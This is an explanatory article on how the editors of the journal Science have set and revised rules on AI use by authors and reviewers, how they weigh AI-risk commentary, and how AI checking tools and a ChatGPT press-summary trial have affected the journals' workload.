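# How the editors of the journal Science have handled AI and AI risk

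## Who edits Science, and how does writing about AI get into it?

*Science* is a weekly journal that publishes research, commentary and news from every field of science. Its publisher is the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a membership society founded in 1848 and based in Washington, D.C. Thomas Edison put up money for the first issues in 1880, and *Science* became the official AAAS journal in 1900. Along with its rival *Nature*, it is one of the most prestigious places for a scientist to publish. A paper there can establish a scientist's career, and officials and reporters pay attention to what the journal publishes.

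Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the editors of *Science* have had to decide what authors and reviewers may do with programs that write text. They have also had to choose what to print about artificial intelligence (AI), including warnings from well-known researchers that people could lose control of it. The editors write the rules themselves, but other people write most of what the journal prints about AI, and it is easy to confuse the two. A headline such as "*Science* wants AI regulated" would usually mean that the journal had published an article by outside academics who want AI regulated.

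### The people who decide

AAAS publishes six journals, according to the University of Vermont's *New Study Reveals Editorial Trends at Top Science Journals* (2026). *Science* and *Science Advances*, which is free to read, cover all fields. The other four specialise in immunology, robotics, cell signalling and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments). One editor-in-chief is responsible for all six, which are known as the Science journals. A rule on AI that the editor-in-chief adopts for all of them therefore applies to papers in the robotics journal as much as to papers in *Science*.

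That editor-in-chief is Holden Thorp. AAAS announced his appointment on August 19, 2019, and he started on October 28, according to the National Academy of Medicine's biography *H. Holden Thorp, PhD*. He still held the post in December 2026. Thorp, a chemist, was chancellor of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill from 2008 to 2013, then provost (the chief academic officer) of Washington University in St. Louis until 2019. He also cofounded Viamet Pharmaceuticals, which developed a drug that US regulators have since approved. This background doesn't make him an AI specialist, but he has run the kind of institution that employs most of the journal's authors, and he knows firsthand how research turns into a business. Thorp publishes a list of his outside positions, which includes a venture capital partnership and several consulting roles but no positions with AI developers.

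Valda Vinson, the executive editor, helps run *Science* under Thorp, who does not pick the contents of each issue. She and Thorp signed the November 2023 post that changed the journals' rules on AI-written text. Below them, full-time editors handle the manuscripts, each in a particular area of science. At *Science Advances*, the editors are academics who also do their own research. For many years, Brad Wible has edited the Policy Forum, the section where outside authors argue about policy.

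The news staff is separate from all of these. Its journalists report on science much as newspaper reporters would, and they have no say over which research papers the journal accepts. One of them, Jeffrey Brainard, joined as an associate news editor in 2017 and covers scientific publishing, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's profile *Jeffrey Brainard*. His beat includes his own employer, and he wrote the news story in *Science* when AAAS chose Thorp in 2019.

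### Research papers

Scientists write research papers to report their own new findings. Journals keep most of what happens after submission confidential, so the best account is *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026), which uses AAAS's own records of 110,303 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020.

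At *Science*, a staff editor looks at the manuscript first and may reject it outright. Otherwise the editor usually asks members of the Board of Reviewing Editors for a quick opinion. *Science* set up this board of outside experts in 1985 to cope with the volume of submissions. Its members score the manuscript from 1 to 10 and advise on whether it deserves full review and who should do it. If the editor decides to go ahead, other specialists peer-review the paper in detail. When their reports come back, the editor makes the final decision, often after asking the authors for changes.

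Most papers submitted to *Science* never reach peer review. Out of every thousand submissions in those years, editors rejected about 281 on their own reading and sent 695 to the board. About 174, or one in six, went on to peer review, and 61 of those, roughly one in three, were published.

The advice strongly influences editors' decisions. Manuscripts with board scores of 8 to 10 went to peer review 82% of the time, compared with 5% for scores of 5 or below. Zhang and colleagues used software to rate how favourable the peer reviewers' reports were. Papers whose reports were one standard deviation more favourable than average had a 72% chance of acceptance, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation less favourable. But neither the board nor the reviewers have a vote, and the editor overrules them often enough that a good report doesn't guarantee acceptance.

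Acceptance rates also varied by subject, from 1.7% for a cluster of papers on politics, economics, gender and the social side of COVID to 9.6% for a cluster on viruses, infection and immunity. Zhang and colleagues cannot tell how much of that gap comes from the quality of the papers and how much from editors' preferences. They suggest that editors might hold a subject back for reasons such as an oversupply of AI submissions, but they did not test this. If they are right, an AI paper may face a harder first screening because so many others are submitted.

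These figures are limited because they stop in 2020, before chatbots could draft a passable paper, and mostly cover the years under Thorp's predecessors. The journals also get more submissions now. *Science* and *Science Advances* together received more than 50,000 in 2025, according to *The truth about getting published in science* (2026), a news item from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. That is more than double the yearly average in the records. Sam Zhang, the study's lead author, told the University of Vermont that gatekeepers such as these journals matter more now that people can mass-produce junk science with AI.

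If *Science* publishes an experiment in which a chatbot changed people's political opinions, an editor must have thought the result important to scientists outside the field and must not have considered any of the reviewers' objections fatal. The editor may or may not think that governments should restrict political chatbots. Acceptance also does not prove that the finding is true, because reviewers read a paper closely but seldom repeat the experiment.

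### Policy Forums

In a Policy Forum, outside authors argue for a course of action on a policy question that science bears on. Lawyers and economists write them as well as scientists. *Engaging policy in science writing* (2019), a study of five years of Policy Forums, quotes the journal's instructions to these authors: "Opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged."

The instructions do not specify how far an author should go. *Engaging policy in science writing* distinguishes two ways that science gets into policy. In the "pull" route, officials look for the research they need, as when a congressional committee collects evidence on a question. In the "push" route, scientists bring their findings to officials who may not have asked for them and may need convincing. A Policy Forum can suit either route. An author writing about AI might explain to regulators what current tests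 can detect, or might press a legislature to pass a particular law.

Staff editors work on every Policy Forum article. Many, but not all, also go to outside reviewers, so readers cannot assume that independent experts checked an article just because it appeared in *Science*. Reviewers can confirm that an article accurately reports the findings of an experiment it cites, but whether a proposed licensing scheme would work is a matter of judgement, and the reviewers' judgement may be no better than the authors'.

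### Editorials

An editorial in *Science* has a named author, who may be the editor-in-chief or a guest. In *Nature* and many newspapers, by contrast, an unsigned editorial gives the view of the publication. Thorp says he writes an editorial for *Science* roughly every other week. Staff edit the journal's editorials but do not send them for peer review.

Thorp's editorials are the best evidence of what he thinks about AI. Some also announce policy, which he can set for the journals. In January 2023, he used one to announce rules on text from ChatGPT. Phelan (2026), in *First Editorial of 2026*, a summary for AAAS, explains that the editor-in-chief regularly uses the first editorial of the year to look back on developments at the journals. Thorp devoted the 2026 one to AI. Guest editorials don't set policy. If a guest calls for a treaty on AI, that shows only that the guest wants one and that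 Thorp thought the argument was worth publishing.

Formally, even Thorp's editorials do not represent the views of AAAS. The journal's standing statement, which the subscription agent abe.pl reproduces, describes *Science* as a forum that includes "minority or conflicting points of view" and does not wait for a consensus. It says that authors therefore sign all articles, including editorials and news, and that the views in them are the authors' own. Disclaimers like this are convenient for publishers, but when an editor-in-chief announces a rule that every author must follow, it is the journals' rule, and the disclaimer covers only the arguments about it.

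Thorp also writes a blog for the journal and a newsletter of his own. The newsletter is less closely tied to the institution than the editorials are. Thorp labels it an opinion column whose views are not necessarily those of AAAS, though he donates the revenue to the association and the journal.

Other editors also write for the journal, mostly in short pieces. For example, *In Other Journals* (Ray, Uzogara and colleagues, 2026) is a selection of recent papers from elsewhere, signed by the seven people who chose them. It is fair evidence of what they found interesting, but weak evidence that they share the papers' conclusions.

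### News stories

Staff and freelance reporters write the news stories, and news editors commission and edit them. The stories are not peer reviewed. Reporters check facts by calling people and reading documents, and they normally look for someone who disagrees with the main source.

When a news story in *Science* quotes a researcher who fears that AI will escape human control, it shows that the researcher has this fear and that a journalist found it newsworthy. Thorp may disagree with all of it. The same is true of a story that makes an AI company look good or AAAS look bad.

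### A worked example: a Policy Forum that calls for AI regulation

Suppose six academics submit a Policy Forum arguing that companies should need a government licence before they train the most capable AI systems. The section's editor finds the argument clear and timely, asks for a paragraph on the case against licensing, gets comments from two outside experts, and publishes the article. The best-known AI article of this kind in *Science* is "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (2024), in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for stronger oversight.

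The editors clearly thought the article was worth their readers' attention, and they gave it space that another article could have had. They presumably also consider AI regulation a serious subject, since they would otherwise have had little reason to devote a page to it.

Publishing the article does not show that the editors want licensing. An editor can print a proposal because it is the clearest statement of a view that many people hold, or because it will provoke a useful reply. The article is even weaker evidence of Thorp's views, since he may not have helped choose it, and it is no evidence of an official AAAS position. It also doesn't show what the two outside experts thought of licensing. One of them might have thought it a terrible idea and still advised the editor to publish because the authors had made their case fairly.

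Several such articles would be somewhat better evidence. If *Science* printed ten Policy Forums in favour of AI regulation and none against, a reader might reasonably suspect that the editors favour regulation. But the same pattern would appear if opponents of regulation seldom submitted articles to *Science*, and a reader would need to see what the editors rejected to know which explanation was right. The records Zhang and colleagues released do not help, because they cover regular research articles.

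An editorial by Thorp supporting licensing would show his own position, but not that of Vinson, Wible or the rest of the staff. Without one, the accurate way to report the imaginary article is that six academics called for licences in *Science*.

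## What may authors and reviewers do with AI, and how have the rules changed?

In January 2023 the Science journals barred authors from using any text written by AI. That November the journals began to allow such text if authors disclosed it, and by January 2026 authors could use AI to polish their English without disclosing it. Authors could not list an AI program as a coauthor at any point.

### The ban of January 2023

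On January 27, 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Science* printed Thorp's editorial *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (2023). Thorp announced that papers in the Science journals could not contain text, figures, images or graphics from ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and that an AI program could not be an author. He classed violations as scientific misconduct, like plagiarism or altered images. The ban did not cover data sets that researchers deliberately generate with AI as part of a study.

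The formal 2023 policy was slightly softer than the editorial. It ruled out AI text and images "without explicit permission from the editors", so authors could ask for it. Vinson and her deputy, Lauren Kmec, later reproduced the policy's wording in undated slides, *AI in Publishing*.

Thorp gave several reasons. Authors in the Science journals sign a licence certifying that their work is original, and he argued that this already ruled out text from ChatGPT, because using it would be plagiarising from ChatGPT. Authors also certify that they are accountable for the research. More broadly, Thorp worried about carelessness. He wrote that most of the misconduct his journals deal with happens because people pay too little attention, as when someone copies a passage or retouches an image and the coauthors don't look closely. ChatGPT was a new shortcut, and it made glaring mistakes, such as citing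 a study that did not exist. Thorp also mentioned an experiment in which academic reviewers caught only 63% of the abstracts ChatGPT had written.

His last reason was that the scientific record is the product of people struggling with important questions. He thought machines could serve as their tools, but people had to do the thinking and put it into words themselves.

### The reversal of November 2023

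Thorp and Vinson lifted the ban on November 16, 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Authors could now use AI in their research or as a writing aid if they disclosed it in the cover letter and the acknowledgments. They also had to give the tool's name, its version and the full prompt in the methods section. Authors remained responsible for errors, plagiarism, missing citations and any bias the AI introduced, and editors could reject a manuscript that used AI inappropriately.

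Authors still needed the editors' permission to use AI-generated images. The editors would consider requests case by case, for example when a paper was about AI. The journals said this rule might change as copyright law and industry standards developed. They also told authors not to cite sources that AI tools had written "in whole or in part". Read literally, that would rule out citing the AI-assisted papers that the Science journals had just agreed to publish.

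Thorp and Vinson explained that they had started with a very restrictive policy while they waited to see which uses scientists would accept. They pointed to new guidance from other bodies, including the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow. By their account, the journals changed their policy because opinion among scientists and editors had shifted.

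### The rules as of January 2026

Thorp described a further loosening in his January 1, 2026 editorial, "Resisting AI slop". (Slop is poor material that people mass-produce with AI.) The blogger Simanaitis (2026) quotes the main passage in *Resisting A.I. Slop*. Authors may use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to make their text clearer or to help gather references, and they need not disclose either use. They must disclose anything beyond that, such as having an LLM draft part of the manuscript. They may not use AI to create figures.

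Thorp was summarising the policy, and its exact 2026 wording is not established. He did not say when the exemption for language editing began, whether authors who declare AI drafting must still supply the full prompt, or whether editors still make exceptions for images in papers about AI. The rules may have changed again since January.

### One paper under each set of rules

Imagine a paper on coral bleaching. The lead author gives an LLM her notes and has it draft the introduction. An image generator produces an illustration of a reef, and a chatbot writes the code that compares water temperatures with bleaching records.

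| | January 2023 | November 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction drafted by an LLM | No, unless the editors give permission | Yes, if the authors disclose the tool, version and full prompt | Yes, if the authors declare it |
| AI-made illustration | No, unless the editors give permission | No, unless the editors give permission, which is unlikely for a paper on coral | No |
| AI-written analysis code | Probably, if the methods section discloses it | Yes, with the same disclosure as for text | Probably, if the authors declare it |

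The code is the hardest case under the first rules. Thorp's January editorial exempted data sets but did not mention code, which arguably counts as text. In November, he and Vinson wrote that their policy had been to accept AI tools in research if authors disclosed them in the methods section. That would cover the code, but an author who had read only the editorial could reasonably have feared a misconduct charge. A graph that the code drew from real data would raise the same doubt, because the ban also covered figures.

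If the lead author had written the introduction herself and used the LLM only to correct her grammar, she would still have broken the January 2023 rule on a strict reading. The November 2023 rules would have required her to disclose the help, but the January 2026 rules would not.

### Reviewers

The November 2023 rules barred reviewers from using AI because it could breach the confidentiality of the manuscript. Authors send a journal unpublished work on the understanding that only the editors and reviewers will see it. A reviewer who pastes the manuscript into an online chatbot sends a copy to the company that runs the chatbot, and many chatbots retain what users enter, as Vinson and Kmec note. A leak could harm authors who have an unpatented invention or rivals working on the same problem.

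Confidentiality alone does not justify a complete ban, since a reviewer could run an LLM on a private computer without sharing the manuscript. The medical editors' committee (ICMJE) accounts for this in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which says reviewers should not upload a manuscript to a system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors agree. But Vinson and Kmec also list concerns that would apply to a private LLM: authors expect an expert to review their work, and an AI review may be inaccurate.

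By January 2026 the Science journals had relaxed this rule too. Zhang Yuehong's *抵制 AI 垃圾* (2026), a Chinese translation of Thorp's editorial, says that reviewers may not put any part of a paper into an LLM to generate a review, but may use AI to improve the text of a review if they declare it. This seems sensible, though it weakens confidentiality a little, because a review usually describes the paper's findings and a reviewer who has a chatbot polish it may reveal them.

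Some reviewers at other journals use LLMs. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) ran a detector on its journals' peer reviews and found that 5% of those from 2024 contained text that an LLM had probably written. Reviewers rarely disclose this use. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, covers 13 medical journals. At the journal with the highest rate, 0.9% of reviewers declared that they had used AI.

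### Other journals' rules

*Nature* published its own rules on January 26, 2023, the day before Thorp's editorial appeared in print. It also refused to accept an LLM as an author, because an author must be accountable for the work, but it let researchers use LLMs if they documented the use in the methods or acknowledgments. *Science* adopted roughly the same position almost ten months later.

The Science journals' ban on AI-written content had been the only one among the policies that Purdy examined in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*. Bans were still rare in January 2025. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields and found that 27 prohibited AI text, 3,556 required disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy on it.

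In March 2023, *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT*, a guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen, criticised *Science*, *Nature* and Elsevier for reacting to a few stunts in which people listed ChatGPT as an author, and ignoring uses such as searching and summarising the literature. This was a fair criticism of Thorp's first editorial, which mentioned neither use. The 2026 rules do cover help with references.

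The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says it added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. The section rules out AI authors and asks people to disclose which AI tool they used at any stage of preparing a manuscript, and for what purpose. It makes no exception for language editing, so the coral researcher who used AI only to correct her grammar would have to disclose that to a journal that follows ICMJE, but not to *Science*. However, ICMJE does not ask for the prompt or the version, and its AI section does not ban AI-made images.

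While some journals are relaxing their rules on AI, *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, tightened its guidance in August 2026. Authors may no longer use AI for references, opinion pieces, letters or clinical images, according to RheumNow.

### Do the reasons support a ban?

Accountability is a good reason not to accept AI authors. Someone has to answer questions about a paper, correct its errors and take the blame if the data turn out to be fake. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that even AI systems that can carry out research independently cannot be morally responsible for what they contribute, so the scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose their contribution and answer for the results.

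The philosopher Neil Levy has objected that in large collaborations, often no human can answer for the whole paper either, so it is hard to see why this should disqualify only the AI. In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) replies that each author need only be able to understand, justify and defend the claims in their own contribution, and that an AI model cannot do even this. The claim about AI looks less certain than it did in 2023, now that chatbots can defend an argument at length. But a journal also needs authors who would bear the consequences of fraud, and a program has no job or reputation to lose.

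None of this supports a ban on AI text, because a scientist can check and take responsibility for a paragraph she did not write, as she already does with her coauthors' paragraphs. The originality argument is weaker still, because plagiarism means passing off someone else's work as one's own, and an author who credits ChatGPT isn't doing that. An LLM might reproduce a human writer's sentences without credit, which would be plagiarism, but the November 2023 rules make authors responsible for that.

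Thorp's worry about attention is more serious. Scientists often discover a gap in their argument while writing the paper, and they may miss it if an LLM writes a smooth paragraph that hides it. Mirończuk distinguishes routine delegation, such as language editing, from cognitive delegation, in which the AI's output shapes what the paper claims or how it supports those claims. The 2023 ban fit this distinction poorly. A researcher could let a chatbot choose her hypothesis and still comply if she wrote up the study in her own words, while one who did all the thinking herself would be guilty of misconduct if she had a chatbot correct her prepositions.

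The ban was also hardest on scientists whose first language is not English. They could pay a human editor to correct a manuscript, but not use a free chatbot to make the same corrections. These scientists appear to have gained a lot from LLMs. He and Bu estimate that AI text has grown faster in papers from non-English-speaking countries, above all China. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics, which Mirończuk cites, more than 90% found AI editing and translation acceptable under at least some conditions.

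The journals would also have struggled to enforce a ban. By Thorp's own figure, reviewers missed more than a third of the fake abstracts, and detection software both misses AI text and flags human writing. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* for their paper *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*. In months before chatbots became popular, it flagged up to 2.2% of articles, most of them presumably false alarms, and even a 2% error rate is a serious problem when the charge is misconduct. The detector flagged only 6 of the 15 articles whose authors said they had used an LLM for the writing, though some may have used too little for it to count. He and Bu warn that detection methods can mistake the typical phrasing of non-native English speakers for AI text.

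The best defence of the ban is that it was temporary. In early 2023 nobody knew what scientists would do with ChatGPT, and the journals could easily loosen a strict rule later. Calling every violation misconduct while the rules were still provisional is harder to defend.

### How often do authors disclose?

A disclosure rule also relies on honesty, and most authors who use AI don't seem to disclose it. He and Bu searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI writing assistance, or about 0.1%. They estimate that in the first quarter of 2025, one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it. They searched only the methods and acknowledgments, so they would have missed disclosures made in cover letters. They also couldn't distinguish polishing from drafting, and some journals, now including *Science*, let authors polish with AI without disclosing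 it.

Journals receive more disclosures of AI use when they ask every author. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts, while earlier studies found usage rates of 28% to 76%. At the JAMA Network journals, authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts, and the rate rose from 1.7% to 6.0% between August 2023 and October 2025, according to *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (Awesome Capital, 2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report.

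Studies that use detectors also find a gap between AI use and disclosure. Wolfrath and colleagues' detector flagged 11.3% of the *JAMA Network Open* articles from March 2025. Over the whole period from January 2022, only 3.1% of flagged articles included a disclosure that an LLM had helped with the writing. Price reports that 23% of the abstracts submitted to the AACR's journals in 2024 probably contained AI text, and that less than 25% of authors disclosed using AI, though disclosure was mandatory. None of these studies gives a separate figure for the Science journals.

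Some authors may not know what to report. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) covers 65 computer science conferences, 35 of which had disclosure policies. None of the policies from the field's major societies specified which details to disclose. The Science journals clearly required the tool, version and full prompt.

Others may keep quiet because disclosure could make people trust them less. Mirończuk describes an experiment in which 402 Americans, none recruited as experts, judged researchers who had delegated part of a project. They had less trust in a researcher who had delegated to an LLM than in one who had delegated to a PhD student, and expected less accurate work. If scientists and editors react the same way, authors take a risk by disclosing AI use. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA Network study, told MedPage Today that journals "simply have to trust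 authors to be honest".

Even an honest disclosure may omit what a reader most needs to know. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which of their choices it shaped, and proposes that researchers keep a short record of those choices as they work. For the coral paper, the full prompt would show that a chatbot wrote the code. A decision record could also show whether the chatbot or the biologist decided to leave out the reefs with missing temperature data, and why.

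## Does AI make the journal's own work better, or slower and more expensive?

Thorp thinks AI makes the journal's work both better and more expensive. AI tools improve the papers by finding faults that editors used to miss, but they also raise costs, because people have to read every report the tools produce and deal with every fault. He made this case in the first days of January 2026, in the editorial "Resisting AI slop" and in his newsletter. On July 16 he returned to it in a gloomier editorial, *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), subtitled "Slower, worse, and more expensive".

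### Thorp's argument

Thorp is fairly cheerful about the tools in the January editorial. He writes that AI lets *Science* identify problems more rigorously than before, though it takes "more human effort, not less" (quoted by Simanaitis). He doubts that AI will destroy jobs on a large scale, because most earlier technologies didn't. He adds that a small family of journals can put more work into each paper and is therefore less susceptible to slop (quoted by Phelan).

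In the newsletter post *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, Thorp describes the experience behind this view. He lists eight technologies he helped introduce over 30 years, from laptops in classrooms to electronic health records. Each time, salespeople told him he could do more and save money because he would need less human effort. "Every single time, they were half-right," he writes. He could do more, but he spent up to hundreds of millions of dollars on systems such as Epic (health records) and Workday (accounting and personnel), and then needed extra people to run them. He sees AI tools for checking papers the same way, because the journal has to pay for the licence and still needs people to analyse the reports and resolve each problem.

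Two of Thorp's analogies concern whole industries. Fifteen years ago, people predicted that massive open online courses would put universities out of business. By his account, the University of Virginia fired its president for adopting them too slowly, though she got her job back. Online courses became a sideline, and universities grew. People also expected the internet to eliminate journals, but it made commercial publishers bigger and more profitable.

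The July editorial begins with "faster, better, and cheaper", a slogan that Daniel Goldin popularised as head of NASA in the 1990s. Thorp contrasts it with the ideas of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who wrote *The Principles of Scientific Management*. Taylor encouraged companies to use surveillance to make employees work harder and longer, and managers took over knowledge and decisions that had belonged to the workers. Thorp sees "some Taylorism" in publishing now, because checking AI-generated papers creates bottlenecks and takes more human effort.

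These analogies are weaker than they look. Thorp picks technologies from his own career and leaves out some that did eliminate work, such as the computer typesetting that replaced the compositors who set journal pages by hand. He also counts total spending, which can rise while the cost per student falls, as when a university spends 20% more and teaches twice as many students. The comparison with Taylor is the weakest, because managers imposed the faster pace in his factories, whereas scientists choose to write with LLMs and editors have to do the extra work.

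"More expensive" covers two separate costs. The journals pay for their own AI checking tools, which they could cancel. They also pay to examine papers that authors wrote with AI, and they would have to do that even if they used no AI tools.

### The journals' own tools

The best-documented tool is software from the company DataSeer, which AAAS tried on papers it had already published. *Science* requires authors to put all data and code in the paper or a permanent public repository, with exceptions for reasons such as privacy and security. In 2024 it hired DataSeer to find out how many authors complied. The software searched all 2,680 research papers that *Science* published from 2021 to 2024 for signs of sharing, such as repository links and supplementary files with "dataset" in the name. Vinson and Kmec (2026) discussed the results in a January 1 blog post, *Leveraging metrics to drive data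 sharing at the Science journals*, and the data are public under the same title (2025). The table compares *Science* with two other publishers, the Public Library of Science (PLOS) and Taylor & Francis.

| | *Science* | PLOS | Taylor & Francis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that shared data anywhere | 69% | 74% | 24% |
| Papers that shared data in a repository | 56% | 26% | 11% |
| Papers that shared code, out of those that generated code | 41% | 29% | 8% |

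Thorp called the initial results "encouraging". Reviewers brought together by PREreview, an organisation for open peer review, were less impressed. They pointed out that 679 papers, a quarter of the total, had generated data but not shared it, and that the dataset's summary omitted this number. They also objected that the blog post gave the rate of data sharing for all papers but the rate of code sharing only for papers that generated code. Across all papers, 23% shared code. The comparison with other publishers is also weak, because the three sets of papers cover different years and the Taylor & Francis figure for overall sharing seems to count only sharing through repositories.

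The reviewers also found no published check of the software against human readers. According to the software, 78% of *Science* papers generated data in 2022 and 96% did in 2023. Scientists can't have changed their habits that much in a year, so the software probably changed. 69% is disappointing for a journal that makes sharing compulsory, even allowing for some exceptions, but the editors had no figure before.

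The exercise also shows how a tool creates work. No editor would have had time to search 2,680 papers for missing data. Now that software has done it, anyone who wanted to fix the problem would have to check that the software was right about each flagged paper, then write to 679 sets of authors, about 170 for each year of papers. STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*, an account from the publishers' trade association, adds that authors often failed to share the values behind their graphs. *Science* planned to tighten the requirement to share them in 2026, which would give staff more to check.

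DataSeer also worked on the MDAR checklist, a form on which life scientists describe their materials, design, analysis and reporting. Four of the Science journals have required it since 2019, and many authors find it slow and difficult to complete. In a pilot, DataSeer's software filled in the form with some human help, and authors confirmed the entries and added what was missing. STM says these checklists were much more thorough than the ones authors completed themselves, but took too much work from DataSeer and *Science* staff for the journals to use them widely. The pilot therefore moved some work from authors to staff, and Thorp's budget records the staff time but not the hours authors saved.

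AAAS then tried having software produce the whole checklist from the manuscript, without the human help. UKSG's *AAAS expands DataSeer partnership to automate research reporting for Science* (2026) announced the six-month pilot on April 9. If it works, AAAS wants to use the software for every revised life sciences paper at the four journals. The six months should have ended in October, but AAAS does not appear to have published a result. The pilot is the best test so far of Thorp's claim. An accurate automatic checklist would save authors time and take editors almost none, but editors would have to check an unreliable one against the paper.

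The journals use Proofig to look for duplicated and altered images. *Science* announced on January 4, 2024 that it would use the tool at all six journals, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Science Journals to Investigate Image Fraud with AI Tools*. Staff run it only after authors have revised a paper. Most submissions never reach that stage, so a large increase in poor manuscripts should have little effect on the number of Proofig reports. There seem to be no public figures on how many papers Proofig flags at the Science journals, how many of those are false alarms, or how long staff spend on each.

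### When does a screening tool save time?

The effect of an AI tool on the journal's work depends mostly on what staff did before they had it. Only one number in the following illustrative calculation comes from data. Offord's *Study: 35,000 Papers May Have Retraction-Worthy Image Duplication* describes an analysis of 960 papers from a biology journal, which found improperly duplicated images in about 6% of them.

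Suppose a journal screens 1,000 papers, 60 of which have a faulty image. The tool flags 200 papers, including all 60, and an editor needs 30 minutes to assess each flag. Each real fault then takes 3 hours to sort out with the authors. Without the tool, an editor could spend 10 minutes checking each paper by eye and find all 60 faults, or spend 2 minutes on each and find 15.

| Method | Hours of screening | Faults found | Hours sorting out faults | Total hours |
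|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick look | 33 | 15 | 45 | 78 |
| Careful check by eye | 167 | 60 | 180 | 347 |
| Tool | 100 | 60 | 180 | 280 |

The tool takes 67 fewer hours than the careful check and 202 more than the quick look. In general, it saves screening time if the share of papers flagged, multiplied by the minutes per flag, is less than the minutes an editor would spend on each paper by eye. Here the product is 0.2 × 30, or 6 minutes. If the tool flagged 400 papers instead of 200, the product would be 12 minutes, and the careful check would be faster.

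Thorp's experience sounds like a move from the quick look to the tool. If so, two-thirds of the added time goes on sorting out the 45 extra faults. The journal is spending that time to meet a higher standard, and meeting it by eye would take even longer.

The table leaves out the licence fee and the 45 faults that the quick look misses, some of which readers will find after publication. Retraction Watch's *ORI sanction and news coverage prompts sleuthing, retraction* describes such a case at *Science Signaling*. A researcher reported duplicated images on March 13, the journal retracted the paper on July 14, and he called that surprisingly quick. If each such case took staff 20 hours, the tool would break even once readers had reported about 10 of the 45.

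### Could ChatGPT do a writer's job?

The checking tools mostly do things that nobody did as thoroughly before. But the journals' press office tested whether AI could take over a task that its staff already did. Its SciPak team summarises new papers for reporters in 250 to 350 words. In September 2025, Eisenstadt (2025) reported in *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards".

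The test began in December 2023 and ran for about a year. The writers nominated up to two papers a week, around 64 in total, that they had already summarised. ChatGPT summarised each one using three prompts, ranging from a simple request for a lay summary to the team's own template. The writer of the human version then scored ChatGPT's summaries from 1 to 5 on how compelling they were and whether they could go out with the team's other summaries. The averages all fell between 2 and 3, Eisenstadt said in Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI*.

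ChatGPT could restate a study but rarely explained how it fitted into its field. It called so many papers "groundbreaking" that the team changed the prompt to forbid the word. When the writers asked for a summary of two related studies, it covered only one. In Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*, Eisenstadt gives her most worrying example, the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds", for a study that had found only a correlation. She said an editor would have to read the whole paper to catch that error, so the tool would save no time. ChatGPT did much better on review articles, in which a human expert has already done the explaining.

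The writers knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were comparing them with their own work, so they may have been harsh. Eisenstadt defended this design by arguing that only someone who knew the paper would notice if a summary left out that the subjects were mice. The team also gave ChatGPT no sample summaries to imitate and barely changed the prompts all year.

The bigger problem is that the team used models from the GPT-4 era, which OpenAI has replaced several times since, and no reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do. In November 2025 Eisenstadt had no plan to repeat her test. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* describes a study from February 2026 on a related task. Experts preferred reviews from OpenScholar, a specialised AI system, to human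 ones 51% or 70% of the time, depending on the version, but preferred ChatGPT's only 31% of the time.

### Papers that authors write with AI

Some of the best evidence on how authors' use of AI affects journals comes from a paper published in *Science* by academics at Cornell and Berkeley. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers that scientists post online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had an OpenAI model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, compared the word frequencies of the two versions, and used the differences to flag AI text in later abstracts. They counted an author as an LLM user from the first flagged paper onward, then compared changes in these authors' output with those of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

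LLM users' output rose by 36% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science and law). The gains were largest for scientists who probably had the most trouble writing in English. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 40% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

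Kusumegi and colleagues also measured the complexity of the writing by the length of sentences and words. More complex papers were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. Sophisticated prose used to be a weak sign of careful work, but editors can no longer rely on it. Mathijs de Vaan, one of the researchers, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* that evaluators now face more articles, including weak ones "that look really good on the outside".

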